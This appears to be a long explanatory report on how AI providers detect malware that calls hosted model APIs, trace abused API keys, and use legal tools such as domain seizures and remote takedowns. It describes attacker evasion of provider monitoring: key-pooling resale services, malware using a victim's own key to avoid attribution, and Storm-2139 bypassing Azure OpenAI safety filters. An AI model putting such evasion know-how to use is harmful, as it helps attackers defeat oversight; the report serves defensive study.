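Some of the protections that companies list do little to find malicious customers. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that when a journalist asked how Google monitors the use of Gemini, a spokesperson's answer included classifiers for prompt injection and the cleaning of formatted text. These measures mainly protect Gemini's users from hostile content and would not normally reveal that a paying customer is malware.

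OpenAI appears from its logs to run automatic classifiers on API traffic. It also works with Microsoft, which sells AI services and investigates break-ins at other companies. In February 2024 the two companies jointly described five state-backed groups that had used ChatGPT for tasks such as research and scripting. They worked together again on SesameOp. Such partnerships help because each company has records the other lacks.

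#### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed study from inside a provider. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had found some of them, and Anthropic's threat intelligence team had found the others. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave them 13,873 observations.

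They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score has three parts: who the attacker appears to be, how much the model contributed, and what harm followed or could have followed. Many traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any factor makes the score zero. Anthropic adds them instead, which suits a provider because a provider can rarely tell from its logs what happened to a victim. If it multiplied them, an account that had built working malware would score zero when Anthropic knew of no harm.

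The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures don't measure how many attackers Anthropic missed.

The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk, which is the study's most useful finding for detection. The median account used 16. Some low-risk accounts used 30, as many as the attacker with the maximum risk score of 100, who ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. That attacker stood out by having Claude carry out successive stages of the attack with little human direction. Attackers who used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network also had higher risk scores than average, but there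 were only 54 of them.

Anthropic has responded by extending its classifiers and probes (the term usually means small detectors that read a model's internal activity). It is also developing ways to recognise long sequences of autonomous actions, and now blocks some prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrive.

These changes should help most against attackers who use Claude at length. About 80% of the accounts in the study had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so they mostly belonged to people building or running attacks with its help. Such work produces long conversations that may reveal an attacker's purpose. Malware with a built-in API key may only send the same short request repeatedly, so the study is weaker evidence that Anthropic could find such a key.

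### Why most alerts would be false

A provider that monitors its own traffic would mostly flag innocent customers, even with an accurate detector, because malicious keys are so rare.

Suppose a provider has 10 million active keys and malware uses 200 of them. The provider's detector flags 95% of the malicious keys and 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and they probably make the detector look better than a real one would be.

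| | Keys | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by malware | 200 | 95% | 190 |
| Used by ordinary customers | 9,999,800 | 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | | about 10,190 |

Only 190 of the 10,190 alerts, under 2%, are correct. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 1,700 hours to check them all, or most of a working year. A provider that automatically suspended every flagged account would cut off more than 50 innocent customers for each malicious one.

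Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more of the malicious keys. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, fewer than 2% of alerts would be correct even if the detector found all 200 malicious keys. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, there would be about 100 false alerts, and roughly two thirds of all alerts would be correct.

The provider could also require a second sign of malicious use before it acts. If a second detector were just as accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, both would flag about 180 malicious keys and 10 innocent ones. In practice the mistakes would overlap. For example, a legitimate tool for managing Windows computers might well look suspicious to both detectors for the same reasons.

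A key that an analyst has recovered from confirmed malware avoids most of this problem. The provider can look up the key and find the account, rather than having to pick it out from 10 million others. It still has to consider whether the attacker stole the key, but it has little reason to doubt that the malware uses it. This applies only if someone has examined the sample. The 6,000 keys in the SentinelLABS search were mostly innocent too, so a provider that banned every account whose key appeared on VirusTotal would again ban mostly innocent customers.

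The malware's prompt can be as useful as its key. If every copy sends the same long and unusual text, the provider can search for that text across all its customers and may find other accounts that the attacker uses. Few innocent customers would send it, apart from researchers testing the malware. The provider will probably get the best results by combining both methods, using a malware sample from outside to learn exactly what to search for in its customers' requests.

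Botnet defenders rarely face this problem so severely, because nearly every computer that contacts a sinkhole is infected or belongs to a researcher.

### Marked documents

Another way to avoid false alarms is to plant something that a provider can recognise with near certainty. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, by six researchers at New York University, proposes doing this with documents. A canary here is a file that an organisation plants to find out if someone takes it, and steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

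An organisation hides an identifier in the text of some of its files. If malware steals one of these files and sends it to a hosted model for analysis, the provider's filter extracts the identifier and checks it before the model processes the text. The provider can then block the request and alert the organisation. It doesn't need to judge what the document is about or whether the request sounds malicious.

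One version marks existing documents with changes that a reader can't see. The other uses a small language model to write decoy documents whose wording carries the identifier, then adds invisible marks.

False alarms are extremely unlikely because each identifier is a 128-bit number, which has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values. If the provider's list holds 10 million identifiers, a random value has about a 3 in 10<sup>32</sup> chance of matching one of them (10<sup>7</sup> ÷ 2<sup>128</sup>). The researchers also ran their four decoders on 100 unmarked documents under two checking systems, 800 trials in all, and had no false matches.

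#### How well the marks survived

The researchers tested each method on 100 texts, which they put through changes that text might undergo on its way to a model. All the marked documents remained detectable after ordinary copying and routine clean-up by software, but not after deliberate attempts to strip the marks. The decoys held up better against deliberate stripping, with 97% still detectable, and 99% were detectable after routine clean-up. Adding one more kind of mark to the decoys cut the 97% to zero, because the marks interfered with each other. Neither version remained detectable after a language model rewrote the text.

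The researchers also ran ransomware modelled on PromptLock in an isolated virtual machine with 288 files. They had planted ten that looked sensitive and used two of these as canaries. Without the filter, the ransomware took 177 seconds to search the machine, encrypt files and write a ransom note. The filter stopped it after 63 seconds in the run with marked documents and after 113 seconds in the run with decoys. Both times, the filter acted when the ransomware first sent a canary's contents to the model, and no files were encrypted.

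This is a good demonstration that the parts work together, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers did only one run of each kind. The ransomware picked ten valuable-looking files out of 288, and the researchers had planted ten canaries, so it was likely to pick at least one. The model ran on the researchers' own network, with their filter directly in front of it, and no commercial provider took part.

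The time and computation needed to detect the decoys could also be a problem. Checking for invisible marks takes less than a thousandth of a second per request, but checking the wording takes about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and requires a language model. The researchers suggest stopping as soon as the fast check finds a match, but that saves time only on requests that contain a canary. Nearly all requests to a provider would contain none, so the filter would have to run both checks on them.

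The researchers acknowledge the scheme's main limits. It works only if the provider agrees to look for the marks or a filter on the organisation's own network checks for them. It can't detect malware that uses a model on the attacker's own machines. The researchers also leave open how organisations and providers would exchange keys and warnings, and what privacy law would allow.

A match doesn't prove that malware was involved. In a survey the researchers cite, 34.8% of the data employees gave to AI tools was sensitive, so many alerts from marked documents would presumably come from staff who wanted a summary. Decoys should give a clearer signal, because employees have no reason to use them.

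Canaries would also miss malware that never sends a document to the model, such as PROMPTSTEAL and HONESTCUE. QUIETVAULT might trigger one when the victim's AI tool searches files. The method therefore suits malware that uses a model to read stolen files. So far, little malware uses hosted models, and only a small part of it does this.

### What monitoring misses

#### Customers whose requests leave no text

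A provider can search old requests for a newly discovered prompt only if it still has them. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days, which would not help with malware as old as MalTerminal was when researchers found it. If a customer has zero data retention, the provider has no stored text to search. An attacker would probably struggle to get zero data retention, but could steal an API key from a company that has it.

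The provider can still check requests for known patterns as they arrive and keep only the result. When a researcher reports a new prompt, however, the provider can start watching for it but can't find out who sent it earlier.

This problem matters less for a key found in a malware sample, because the provider can match the key to an account without the prompts. The PROMPTSTEAL malware may be the best surviving record of what it requested.

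#### Traffic through other companies

When requests arrive through an aggregator, the company that runs the model can still judge each one separately. But it may not know which ones came from the same person, so it can miss the patterns that make an account look suspicious. The aggregator can see those patterns, but may have less experience investigating attackers.

Some resellers have no interest in helping. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes Xanthorox, a service that was sold to criminals as an independent AI model but depended on other companies' commercial models. Fishbein notes that some middlemen leave the model provider with no usable identity to pursue. The provider can close a middleman's account, but doing so reveals little about the middleman's customers.

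Malware that spreads its requests across several providers causes a similar problem. Each of the four companies whose models CLOSEDQUORUM calls would receive only some of the requests, and none would see the vote that decides what the malware does.

#### Requests that look like ordinary work

An IT department replacing old laptops might request the same Windows commands as PROMPTSTEAL, and HONESTCUE's prompt looks just as harmless. A classifier strict enough to flag these requests would also flag many from administrators and programmers.

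The pattern of requests may reveal more than their wording. An administrator at a desk would not use one key to send identical text from hundreds of unrelated networks, but a phone app with a built-in key could produce that pattern. According to Fishbein, at least 65% of the files with keys in that search were Android apps. To distinguish malware from such an app, a provider would need other evidence, such as a sample of the program that makes the requests.

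#### Refusals that nobody follows up

A model's refusal of a malicious request is useful evidence only if the provider looks at it. Cisco Talos reported in August 2026 that refusals had done little to stop the attackers whose records of AI use it had collected. A provider that counts each refusal as a success could therefore miss an attacker who continues after being refused.

Providers can't follow up every refusal, because models also refuse requests from students, novelists and security staff. Repeated prompts are a better guide. A person who is refused usually rephrases the request or gives up, whereas malware with a fixed prompt will send the same words from the next victim's machine. An account with dozens of refusals for the same prompt, sent from different places, deserves a closer look even if no single request does.

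By the time VOLTA gives up on Claude and tries another model, Anthropic has already received the victim's data. Unless someone at Anthropic or OpenRouter investigated Claude's refusal, the operator could keep using the same account for the next victim.

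## Working out who is behind an API key

A provider that traces malicious requests to an API key can identify the account but not who sent the requests, because its servers accept the key from anyone who has a copy. After Microsoft's investigators found SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's service to relay messages, OpenAI disabled an API key and the account it belonged to. Although the two companies had investigated together, Microsoft (2025) said only that the key and account were "believed to have been used by the actor", which is enough certainty to close an account but not to accuse a person.

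The account behind a key may belong to:

- the attacker, who opened it, possibly under a false name
- an unrelated customer whose key the attacker stole
- a reseller that sold access to the attacker, or a customer whose stolen key the reseller is using
- the victim, if the malware found the key on the infected computer

The name and payment card on an account come from the attacker only if the attacker opened the account. Otherwise they belong to somebody else, and a provider that assumes the account holder is the attacker will blame a victim or a middleman.

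### Accounts that attackers open

The network addresses from which someone opened an account, created a key or checked the bill can be more useful than those on requests made with the key, which often belong to victims. An attacker can hide behind a relay each time, but one lapse may give investigators a lead.

Banks normally check their customers' identities, so a payment card can lead police to a name, though it may be the wrong one. CLOSEDQUORUM's developer, whom Fetterman linked to carding forums, could presumably have paid with a stolen card. Some accounts involve no payment. Fishbein points out that Hugging Face's free tier doesn't require a credit card.

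### Stolen keys and the resale market

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated several cases of LLMjacking across several cloud and model providers in 2026 and published its findings with Google Threat Intelligence Group on 2 November. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reported that the victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. Some incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

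Much smaller customers have suffered too. Maruccia reported in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that a team of three developers in Mexico faced a bill of about $82,000 for two days of use after someone apparently stole their Google key in February. The team normally paid about $180 a month for AI services and said that Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

Thieves sometimes find keys in public code repositories. They test a key by requesting a very short answer, which costs almost nothing and causes no visible jump in use, according to *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of Google's findings. Google therefore advises customers to watch for tiny test requests as well as large bills.

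A thief may also create new keys inside the victim's account. A group Google calls UNC6993 got in through a badly configured key for a service account, which is an account used by software. It then tried to generate more keys and switch on more services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around usage limits, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. A key found in malware might therefore be one the account holder has never seen, and revoking it might leave others working.

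The people who steal access often aren't the people who sell it. Google uses the term "LLM Mixers" for services that pool stolen keys and sell subscribers cheap access to models through their own servers. One such service, Jet Night, offered supposedly unlimited access for about $60 a month. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) notes that Google only believes that Jet Night runs on stolen keys. In the case Google investigated, an attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and Google estimates that use through Jet Night cost the victim almost $1 million. Jet Night would have needed about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that cost.

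Pooling makes it much harder to connect a request with a person. Suppose a reseller has 20 stolen keys and 1,000 subscribers, one of whom runs malware. If the reseller spreads requests evenly, each key carries about a twentieth of the malware's requests, mixed with requests from the other 999 subscribers. The provider could identify all 20 account holders without learning anything about the subscriber who runs the malware. It might recognise the malware's prompt under several keys, but only the reseller would know which subscriber sent it.

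Smith's *AI Token Jacking* reports Unit 42's finding that criminals put stolen keys into resale services within minutes. Techzine describes a similar supply chain for access to exposed model servers, called Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Pillar Security discovered it between December 2025 and January 2026.

Most of this activity is theft of a costly service and has little to do with malware that calls a model, but the two can overlap. One attacker in Google's report resold access under the name D1337-KAIROS and also installed a backdoor that used a model to work through instructions and run commands. A provider that found the backdoor's requests might therefore be dealing with a victim's account, a reseller and a malware operator, although in this case the reseller and the operator were apparently the same.

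### METR's stolen key

Even the owner of a key may take weeks to notice that someone else is using it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, described losing a key in March 2026. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had written with AI, silently switched off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days.

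METR suspects that the attacker searched newly registered websites for names suggesting AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key. Over three weeks, someone used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill.

The theft was hard to spot because METR's staff often run very large tests and were used to odd error messages about usage limits. Not everyone could see the requests that had hit those limits on the internal dashboard, and METR had no way to cap spending on this kind of key. Staff eventually realised that the extra use wasn't part of any test, traced it to the researcher's server and alerted the developer.

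A provider would have had difficulty spotting this theft from the amount of use alone, because METR was the sort of customer that might suddenly send a huge number of requests. The provider could have asked METR whether the requests were its own, which is probably the quickest useful check when a key may have been stolen. The answer would have ruled out METR without identifying the thief, and METR's account of the theft doesn't identify them either.

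### NIK C2 and the victim's own key

NIK C2 can hide its operator behind the owner of the infected computer. Cisco Talos published its analysis of the malware on 29 October (Raghuprasad, 2026, *NIK C2*). NIK C2 consists of a control panel for the attacker and an implant, the program that runs on the victim's Windows machine. The implant has more than 52 commands. It can steal browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallet contents, record keystrokes, watch through the camera and give the attacker a route to other computers on the network. It can also lock the screen and demand a ransom, but it doesn't encrypt files.

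One of the implant's commands sends a prompt to OpenAI. The operator enters the prompt in the control panel, perhaps with stolen data to analyse, and the panel passes it to the implant through the ordinary command-and-control (C2) channel. The implant sends the request to OpenAI from the victim's machine, waits up to 60 seconds for the answer and returns it to the operator. OpenAI therefore receives the victim's network address even when the operator uses their own key.

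Antipov (2026) reported in *Жертва платит за собственный взлом* that the operator normally supplies a key. If the operator doesn't, the implant checks a standard setting on the victim's computer where programmers often keep an OpenAI key. If it finds one, OpenAI charges the victim and records the victim's key as the source of the request. According to Mascellino, Talos considers this deliberate and concluded that it leaves no trace attributable to the attacker.

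This hides the attacker better than using an ordinary stolen key does. When a thief uses a key elsewhere, the requests come from an unfamiliar network, which may raise suspicion. With NIK C2, they come from the computer where the key is normally used. There are probably few requests, too, because an operator types each prompt. The samples request GPT-4 unless the operator chooses another model. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a request for it could stand out in an account that otherwise uses newer models.

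Talos's conclusion about traces is right for the bill and the access log, but it may be too strong for the prompts. If OpenAI still has the text of the prompts, it may be able to find similar wording under other victims' keys, which could connect several break-ins to one operator without identifying them. When operators use their own key, requests under it from several unrelated networks would link the victims to the operator's account.

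The C2 server is a better lead than the OpenAI account. Talos found a live server whose security certificate contained the name "nik-panel", which also appears inside the implant. The server's hosting company and domain registrar presumably have customer records. Finding the server gave Talos moderate confidence that NIK C2 is a working tool and not a demonstration, but Talos has not reported any specific victims.

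If OpenAI revoked the victim's key, the charges would stop and one command would no longer work. The attacker could still use the rest of NIK C2, which has a layered list of C2 addresses so that it can survive losing a server. The victim would need a warning that the computer is infected, and a replacement key would be at risk until somebody cleaned the computer.

### Evidence that can lead to a person

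Malware can contain clues to its author even when it has no working API key. Traces that CLOSEDQUORUM's developer left in the program led Talos to the carding forums, according to TIC's en la Web's *CLOSEDQUORUM* (2026). Such traces, called build artifacts, can include folder names, usernames and project names from the developer's computer.

NIK C2's developers wiped the build dates from every sample Talos examined, but left in a folder path that revealed the project's name and that they had built the implant on a Linux machine. The path helps an analyst recognise the next version, but does little to identify the developers, because many people use Linux and anyone can name a folder. A nickname that also appears on a forum is much more useful, because the same person may have used it years earlier to buy something, ask for help or open an email account.

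Build artifacts are also easy to fake, since a developer can insert someone else's nickname or copy another group's code. Investigators can be more confident when independent records agree, for example when the person who posted about a program on a forum before it became public also paid for its server.

Companies other than the model provider hold most of these records. Jet Night must somehow collect money from its subscribers. CLOSEDQUORUM is designed to send stolen data to Discord, and VOLTA delivers its results through Telegram, so Discord and Telegram may have account details for the recipients. The model provider can ask for help or pass on what it knows, but it usually can't make another company hand over customer records.

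### GameOver Zeus and the charges against Bogachev

GameOver Zeus was a botnet that stole banking credentials and spread Cryptolocker, an early form of ransomware. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers, which passed instructions to each other, so following a connection from one often led only to another victim. Similarly, tracing a request that malware sends to a model API often leads only to a victim's computer.

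On 2 June 2014, US authorities announced that they had disrupted the botnet, and they named its alleged administrator as Evgeniy Bogachev, a 30-year-old from Anapa, Russia. According to the U.S. Justice Department (2014), private security experts helped investigators study the malware and find its weaknesses, and the investigators used traditional legal tools to seize evidence and identify the people involved.

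Nicknames were important to the case. Court documents called Bogachev "Slavik", according to The Washington Times (2014). A criminal complaint in Omaha alleged that he had also used the name "Lucky12345". According to CDRinfo's *FBI Cleanups GameOver Zeus, Cryptolocker Botnets*, prosecutors had brought charges involving that nickname in September 2012, almost two years before they publicly linked it to Bogachev. Garrett Graff reported in a 2017 Wired history of the case that investigators linked an email address to a British server the gang used for its websites, then found the same address on Russian social media sites under Bogachev's name.

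The U.S. Justice Department charged Bogachev in Pittsburgh with 14 counts, including computer hacking, bank fraud and money laundering. The Omaha complaint concerned an earlier variant of the malware, Jabber Zeus. Officials apparently also suspected him of writing the original Zeus, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Charges Russian Citizen in Cyber Conspiracy* (2014). Evidence that someone wrote malware doesn't prove that they ran a botnet, or vice versa. The same distinction would matter with VOLTA, whose developer probably has customers.

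No arrest followed, and the case never reached trial. Russia does not extradite its citizens. The FBI put Bogachev on its Cyber's Most Wanted list, as International Business Times' *GameOver Zeus Disrupted* reported. The State Department offered a reward of up to $3 million in 2015, and the Treasury sanctioned him in 2016. These steps probably made it riskier for Bogachev to travel and for others to do business with him. But disrupting the botnet didn't require catching him, and a model provider can likewise cut off malware without knowing who runs it.

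The comparison with botnet takedowns is less encouraging for identifying attackers. Investigators in the GameOver Zeus case had years of records from several sources and could obtain more through the courts. A model provider may have only an account that uses a false name or belongs to a victim. Its records could still help investigators if they contain something the attacker reused elsewhere, such as an email address.

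### How much each step requires

A provider needs much less information to protect people than to hold someone responsible. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes how the security researcher Silas Cutler finds and reports exposed keys without needing to know whether anyone has stolen them. According to the identity company Okta, some AI providers automatically log affected users out and remove their payment cards when they detect abuse. These measures can limit a customer's losses before anyone looks for a thief.

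A company can also sue before it knows the defendants' names, as Microsoft did against the group it calls Storm-2139. Criminal charges usually require evidence about a particular person, even if prosecutors know that person only by a nickname at first. To blame a state, an investigator has to recognise a group from its methods, targets and infrastructure, and have separate grounds for connecting it with a government. Google attributed PROMPTSTEAL to a Russian government-backed group without publicly naming the malware's programmer or the owner of the API key.

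| Step | What someone needs to establish | What can remain unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking a key | Malware or a thief is using the key | Who the attacker is | OpenAI disabled the key used by SesameOp |
| Warning a victim | Who owns the exposed key or infected computer, and how to reach them | Everything about the attacker | KeyDrop reports exposed keys |
| Suing unnamed defendants | Identifiable conduct caused harm, and accounts, domains or other records connect it to the defendants | Their legal names, at first | Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 |
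| Bringing charges | A particular person probably committed a crime; a conviction requires much stronger proof | Where the person is, and whether police can arrest them | US charges against Bogachev |
| Blaming a state | A particular group carried out the attack, and a government directs or supports it | The names of the individuals and the owner of the key | Google's attribution of PROMPTSTEAL to APT28 |

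## Getting the legal authority to act

A provider doesn't need a court's permission to stop serving a customer who breaks its rules. The terms of service that customers accept when they open an account generally forbid malware and let the provider suspend the account. OpenAI could therefore disable the SesameOp key and account as soon as it was satisfied that they were being used for malware.

People who dismantle botnets rarely have this freedom. The domain names are registered to the attackers, hosting companies usually own the servers, and the victims own the infected computers. Taking over any of these without permission is normally illegal, so defenders need the owner's help or a court order. The companies that disconnected McColo in 2008 were an exception, because McColo was their customer.

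A provider's terms cover only its own service. The provider needs some other authority to give a customer's records to the police, take a reseller's domain names, change anything on an infected computer, or reach a server in another country.

### Taking domains from attackers and resellers

A service like Jet Night, which Google believes runs on stolen keys, can replace each key that a provider revokes. Taking the domains that its subscribers connect to would disrupt it more, but the provider doesn't own them. In 2010, Microsoft worked out how to use the civil courts to take domains it didn't own, in a case against a spam botnet called Waledac.

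A defendant normally has a right to hear about a lawsuit before a court acts on it. In *DNS Abuse*, Microsoft's lawyer Richard Boscovich explained that telling a botnet's operators would give them time to move it and destroy evidence. Microsoft therefore requested a temporary restraining order without notifying the operators, which a US court can grant if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Such an order normally lasts at most 14 days, though the court can extend it, and a private company usually has to put up money to compensate anyone the order wrongly restrains.

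Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia, with claims including computer hacking, sending illegal spam and trespass. On 22 February 2010 the judge ordered 277 domains cut off. Verisign, which runs the .com registry from Virginia, had to switch them off, so it didn't matter that almost all of them had been registered through Chinese companies. Microsoft had four days to act before it had to notify the defendants. It notified them by email, by fax, in person and on a website.

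Nobody came to court to defend the domains, so on 27 October the court gave Microsoft a default judgment and permanently transferred 276 domains to it. Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reports that the operators did know about the case, since they tried to knock the law firm's website offline and threatened a researcher.

The order cut most infected machines off from their controllers within three days, although Microsoft and its partners also had to disrupt the botnet's peer-to-peer traffic by technical means. The order did not remove the malware from the machines, and at the end of August Microsoft still counted just over 58,000 infected network addresses, down from nearly 64,000 in late July.

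The lack of notice was controversial from the start. TheDomains' *Microsoft Gets Hundreds Of Domains Shut Down By A Federal Court* (2010) emphasised that the court had sealed the order and that domain holders learned of it only afterwards. The operators' retaliation is good evidence that they knew about the case, but it doesn't prove that every domain holder did. A judge who hears only one side depends heavily on that side's list of domains being right. In 2014, a similar Microsoft order involving the domain service No-IP cut off legitimate users.

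Attackers can also register new domains after a seizure. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, courts have responded in several cases by appointing a monitor to oversee the case for years, so that Microsoft can take new domains quickly. One such case, concerning Forest Blizzard (Microsoft's name for APT28), began in 2016, and the monitor stayed until March 2025. Three months later, Google identified the group's PROMPTSTEAL malware, so nearly nine years of seizures had not stopped the group.

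#### Storm-2139

The closest precedent for a model provider is Microsoft's case against Storm-2139, because it concerned stolen access to a hosted model. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure OpenAI Service. Members of the group got in with API keys stolen from customers, bypassed the safety filters and sold the access to others. The buyers made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in the same Virginia court that had heard the Waledac case, and obtained an order to seize domains the group used to run its scheme and sell access.

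In February 2025, Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) set out these claims:

- Using stolen keys to enter Microsoft's computers broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.
- Bypassing the service's technical protections broke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.
- The people who ran different parts of the scheme had acted together as a criminal enterprise, under a racketeering law known as RICO.
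- The group had also broken trademark law, trespassed on Microsoft's property and interfered with its contracts.

Microsoft also had to explain why a Virginia court had jurisdiction over defendants in other countries. It argued that they had chosen .org and .net addresses, whose registries are in Virginia, and had copied images to a computer there. As a fallback, it argued that they had deliberately used American companies' services throughout. A provider suing a foreign malware operator could make much the same argument, since the operator chose to call the provider's servers.

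The complaint named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam. Microsoft also identified a defendant in Illinois, but dropped its claims against that person to avoid complications if prosecutors brought criminal charges. It kept the right to bring those claims again. Three of the remaining unnamed defendants had apparently got into the service without generating anything that broke its content rules. Microsoft sued them anyway, so its case didn't depend on what each person had generated.

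Microsoft's list of its cases, which runs to June 2026, includes the domain seizure in the Storm-2139 suit but no judgment, arrests or convictions. It also records arrests in Nigeria after a lawsuit over the phishing service RaccoonO365, and prison sentences in Egypt after a lawsuit over another phishing service, Fake ONNX. A civil case can help lead to punishment, but the Storm-2139 suit has so far been more useful for seizing domains and identifying people.

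The precedent fits malware that uses stolen keys, as PROMPTSTEAL probably did. It fits less well if the attacker opened and paid for the account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using authorized access for an improper purpose does not by itself break the anti-hacking law. The provider could still sue for breach of contract. Its hacking claim would also be stronger if it banned the attacker and the attacker came back. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that continuing to use a service after a clear order to stop can break that law. A provider that expects to sue should therefore notify the account holder that access has ended and keep a record of the notice.

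### Sending commands to infected computers

The Coreflood malware had been stealing banking passwords for nearly a decade when, in April 2011, the US government sought permission to replace its command-and-control (C2) servers and send it a command to stop. Taking the attackers' domains wouldn't have been enough because, according to the Department of Justice, the malware kept recording what victims typed even when the servers didn't respond.

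The government sued 13 unnamed defendants in Connecticut for wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications. On 12 April it seized five servers and 29 domains under criminal warrants, and a judge granted a temporary restraining order covering the rest of the plan. The companies that managed the domains had to direct traffic to a substitute server. When an infected computer in the United States contacted that server for instructions, the server sent back a command to stop Coreflood. The malware started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command.

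The method relied on a weakness in Coreflood. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that the botnet was old and, unlike many newer ones, didn't check whether a command came from its real operators.

The government would be sending commands to hundreds of thousands of private computers without a warrant for each. This was a legal difficulty because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's property from unreasonable searches and seizures. In its *Preliminary Injunction* (2011), which extended the first order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut accepted that the need to protect the public made individual warrants impractical, and that the plan was reasonable and "minimally intrusive".

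The judge also limited what the government could do. It could send the stop command only to computers that it reasonably believed were in the United States. It could keep the network address, port, date and time of each connection, but couldn't store or read anything else the malware sent. Owners who wanted to keep Coreflood could opt out. The government needed an owner's written consent to remove the program altogether.

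The government sent the court papers to the defendants by email and courier and posted them online, but none of the defendants appeared, so no one contested the judge's constitutional reasoning in that case. One district court's order doesn't bind other courts, but this one has been influential. In a later filing against Avalanche, a network that hosted many kinds of malware, the Department of Justice described its plan as very similar to Coreflood and also cited the GameOver Zeus and Dridex cases. In 2017, the department's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* again relied on laws against fraud and interception, this time against Peter Levashov, who ran the Kelihos botnet.

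#### How well the Coreflood order worked

The Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that daily contacts from US computers infected with Coreflood fell by nearly 90% between 13 and 22 April. Contacts from other countries fell by more than 75%, although the server sent those computers no stop command, so other parts of the operation must have contributed a great deal. Antivirus products could catch up with Coreflood because it could no longer download new versions of itself, and the FBI and internet providers were warning victims. Daily contacts are only a rough measure of infected machines, since one computer may restart several times a day.

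The stop command also gave victims time to respond, which these figures don't measure. A hospital network found that about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers were infected. Because Coreflood was no longer running on them, staff could investigate and make repairs without rushing to prevent more data from leaking.

The US order had no force abroad. Estonia seized several related servers after the United States made a request under a treaty between the two countries, according to *Additional Case Documents Coreflood Botnet Network*, a collection that includes an FBI declaration.

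#### What this means for a model's answers

A provider that refuses a request changes nothing on the victim's computer. But PROMPTSTEAL runs whatever commands the model returns, so in theory Hugging Face could have answered with a command that shut the malware down. This would resemble the Coreflood stop command. It would also run a command on a stranger's computer without permission, which the US government thought it needed a court order to do. Good intentions are not a clear defence under the anti-hacking law, and a mistake could damage the victim's system.

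No court appears to have considered such a case. A provider could argue that it only answered a request and that the malware itself ran the answer, but this argument is weak if the provider wrote the answer to control the machine. Refusing the request is much safer legally. If refusing doesn't stop the malware, the provider can take its evidence to the police, who can apply for an order or a warrant.

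#### Rule 41

US investigators have had another option since December 2016, when an amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure took effect. The rule governs search warrants. Before the amendment, a judge could generally approve searches only within the judge's own district, which made little sense for a botnet with victims all over the country. A judge can now approve a remote search of computers elsewhere in two situations:

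- someone has used technical means to hide where the computer or data is
- the investigation concerns criminal damage to computers, and the damaged machines are in at least five of the country's 94 federal court districts

Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant to the people whose computers they search, which they can do electronically. Senator Ron Wyden and civil liberties groups opposed the change because a single warrant could let the government hack many victims. That fairly describes what the second part permits, although investigators have often used it to remove malware. In January 2025, for example, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted the PlugX malware from about 4,200 US computers under such warrants. Police also removed malware remotely in the Emotet and Qakbot operations.

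Rule 41 is no better suited to malware that calls a model than to other malware. PROMPTSTEAL's known victims are in Ukraine, and the rule gives a US judge no authority over foreign computers. VOLTA deletes itself, so investigators would have nothing to remove. NIK C2 stays on the machine and would be a better candidate for a warrant if investigators found enough American victims.

Investigators can serve a warrant on a provider for prompts it has stored, so they don't need remote access to read them. The first part of the amendment could matter more when attackers host the model themselves. If an attacker ran an open-weight model on a hidden server, a judge might approve a remote search of it for prompts and outputs. But if the server turned out to be in another country, the search could break that country's law.

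### Giving prompts and account records to the police

The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, limits what some online companies can tell the government about their customers. Congress wrote it with email and rented computing in mind. It sets separate rules for what a company may volunteer and what the government can force it to disclose.

A company covered by the Act generally can't volunteer the contents of customers' communications to anyone. It also can't volunteer other customer records to the government, but it can give them to another company. As far as this law is concerned, OpenAI could therefore share account details with Microsoft more freely than with the FBI.

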